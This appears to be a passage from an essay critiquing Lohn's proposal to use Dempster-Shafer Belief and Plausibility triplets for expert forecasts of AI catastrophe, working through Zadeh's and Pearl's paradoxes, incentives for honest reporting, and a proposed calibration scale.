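Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling to a simple average partly for a property called external Bayesianity, which he describes as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. Statisticians normally use the term to mean that, if all the experts learn the same new fact, updating each expert's probability and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. The order of combining experts can still matter. For example, if an analyst pools experts A and B equally, and then pools the result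 equally with expert C, C gets half the weight.

Most real panels fall between the two cases because their members share much, but not all, of their evidence. Before choosing a rule, a researcher would need to ask each expert what her evidence is and how strong it is.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lohn concedes that the rules can produce paradoxes, and refers to Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for such calculations, works through the best-known case. Two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% certain of meningitis and the other is 99% certain of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their figures for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict, so Dempster's rule discards it and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001.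 The result is complete certainty that the patient has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

The guide cites a reply by Rolf Haenni (2005), who argued that the fault lies in how people model the case, not in the rule. A small change to the model supports him. If each doctor is only 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 47% each and the tumour 1%. The absurd result arises only if the analyst trusts both doctors completely, even though at least one must be badly wrong.

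The paradox needs at least three outcomes, so it cannot appear in this form when the only outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". It can appear once a researcher divides catastrophes by cause. One expert might be almost sure that terrorists will cause the first AI disaster and another that an accident will, while both give 1% to a deliberate takeover by an AI system. Dempster's rule would make the takeover certain. Yager's rule would assign nearly all the weight to ignorance, which is safer but gives the government little information about what either expert knows.

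### Pearl's objections

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on Bayesian reasoning, objects to Belief as a guide to decisions, as well as to the combination rules. He interprets Belief as the chance that the available evidence is enough to prove a claim, which is seldom what a decision depends on. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a part is to be faulty, not how likely she is to be able to prove it. Similarly, a government preparing for an AI disaster needs to know how likely the disaster is.

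Pearl uses a story about a sandwich to show what can go wrong when people act on Belief. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. His Belief rises to 50% if Mary tells him the sandwich is ham, and also if she tells him it is turkey. Someone who acted on Belief would therefore pay to learn the filling, even though either answer would have the same effect.

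Belief and Plausibility can also stop being bounds on a probability. Before it is combined with other evidence, a triplet for one event can be read as an interval from C to 1 − N. Pearl uses a puzzle about three prisoners to show how this reading fails once new evidence arrives. One of the three is guilty, and each is equally likely to be the one. A jailer, who will not name the first prisoner, says that the second is innocent. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would have chosen. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0% to 50%. Dempster's rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at exactly 50%, which closes the gap between them even though nobody has learned how the jailer chooses. Pearl concludes that the gap does not measure ignorance, which is what Lohn wants to use it for.

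Some consistent intervals do not fit the theory. Suppose an expert divides the future into three exclusive outcomes and says only that none has a probability above 50%, so each interval is 0% to 50%. A Plausibility of 50% for one outcome requires evidence of strength 0.5 that one of the other two will happen. There are three such pairs. Evidence for a single outcome would count towards two of them, but she has none, so the strengths for the three pairs would have to add up to 1.5, and the total cannot exceed 1.

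Experts on AI also tend to reason in conditionals, such as "if developers race, a serious accident is likely". Pearl finds that this theory's usual way of encoding conditionals handles them badly. Suppose someone is 90% certain of an accident if developers race and 70% certain if they don't. She should be at least 70% certain of an accident, but the method gives her a Belief of 63%, the product of the two.

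Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that Belief and Plausibility offer a rich language for describing evidence, close to how people summarise what they have observed. But in the next sentence of his abstract, Pearl argues that the available methods for combining evidence cannot make use of that richness. He suggests letting people describe their evidence in these terms and then converting it into Bayesian updates, as in the formula for odds above. This would keep Lohn's two questions but drop his combination rules. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, a reply to Pearl and Shafer, accepts Pearl's argument under his assumptions, but questions whether the numbers always need a meaning independent of the procedure that uses them.

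### Honesty and practice

Triplets give an expert no more reason to be truthful than stated intervals do. Lohn's brief does not discuss payment, and it is hard to see what a researcher could base payment on. Even a catastrophe in 2060 would not show how strong the evidence for it had been in 2026. The impossibility theorem for scoring intervals applies here too, because a triplet also has two numbers that can vary separately. An expert who wanted stricter regulation could lower N from 0.8 to 0.3 without penalty, which would raise the Plausibility of a catastrophe from 20% to 70%.

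Experts also have little practice with these numbers. Forecasters have spent years comparing their probabilities with outcomes, but hardly anyone has done this with strengths of evidence. Lohn accepts that this could make Belief and Plausibility less accurate than probabilities. He suggests that they could also be more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether her claims are true, as it can be with witnesses in court. He hopes there will never be enough AI catastrophes to test which is more accurate.

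His main reply is that the change is meant primarily to help experts and policymakers think and talk about risk more clearly, rather than to improve accuracy. He presents Belief and Plausibility as a first step towards a wider set of tools, from which an analyst might still choose probability. This is a good defence of the two questions, because an expert who has to state the evidence against a catastrophe separately may notice that she has none, or that she has been treating a lack of evidence as reassurance. The calculations are harder to defend this way, because a policymaker who reads that the Plausibility is 58% will take it as a measurement.

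High Plausibilities are easy to misread because ignorance makes both an outcome and its opposite plausible. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so encourage stronger policies. But for the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the Plausibility of a catastrophe is 99.7% and the Plausibility of no catastrophe is 99.9%. A report that gave only the first figure would frighten people, even though the figure is high only because the expert knows almost nothing.

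### What the two kinds of answer mean

A triplet describes what an expert thinks her evidence supports, which can differ from the bets that set her interval. Our expert, with her interval of 2% to 20%, could give the triplet [0.02, 0.80, 0.18], so that her Belief and Plausibility match the ends of her interval. But she might equally well give [0.02, 0.30, 0.68], because she has little evidence against the disaster that she could set out for a colleague. Her Plausibility would then be 70%, though she would still refuse to bet as though the chance could be above 20%. This triplet doesn't contradict her interval, because her bets also draw on general experience, such as how often predicted disasters fail to happen, which she may not count as evidence about AI.

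An advantage of the triplet is that the expert makes no choices when she reports it, so a researcher does not have to allow for her attitude to unknown odds. But "evidence of strength 0.3" has no agreed meaning, unlike a bet on an urn. One expert may use it for a persuasive argument and another for a single laboratory result.

A researcher could define the scale by comparison with an unreliable alarm. The alarm has a 30% chance of working properly, in which case what it indicates is true. Otherwise, its signal is unrelated to the facts. Evidence has a strength of 0.3 if it supports a claim as well as a signal from this alarm would. Experts could then at least compare their evidence with the same standard.

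The comparison would also help an expert with strong evidence on both sides. Suppose she has two independent pieces of evidence, one of strength 0.7 for the disaster and one of strength 0.7 against it. She cannot report both figures in a triplet, because they add up to more than one. Dempster's rule would turn them into [0.41, 0.41, 0.18] and Yager's into [0.21, 0.21, 0.58]. An expert who combines the two pieces in her head is choosing between the rules without knowing it, so a researcher should record each piece separately before asking for a triplet.

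As of May 2026, Lohn had not seen anyone explore Belief and Plausibility for AI risk. The triplets in his brief are either invented or derived from single probabilities that experts gave to other researchers. A first survey could ask each expert for both an interval and a triplet on questions that resolve within a year, then repeat some of the questions a few weeks later. If experts with the same evidence gave very different values of N, or changed their own values much more than their intervals when asked again, the extra question would add noise to the debate.
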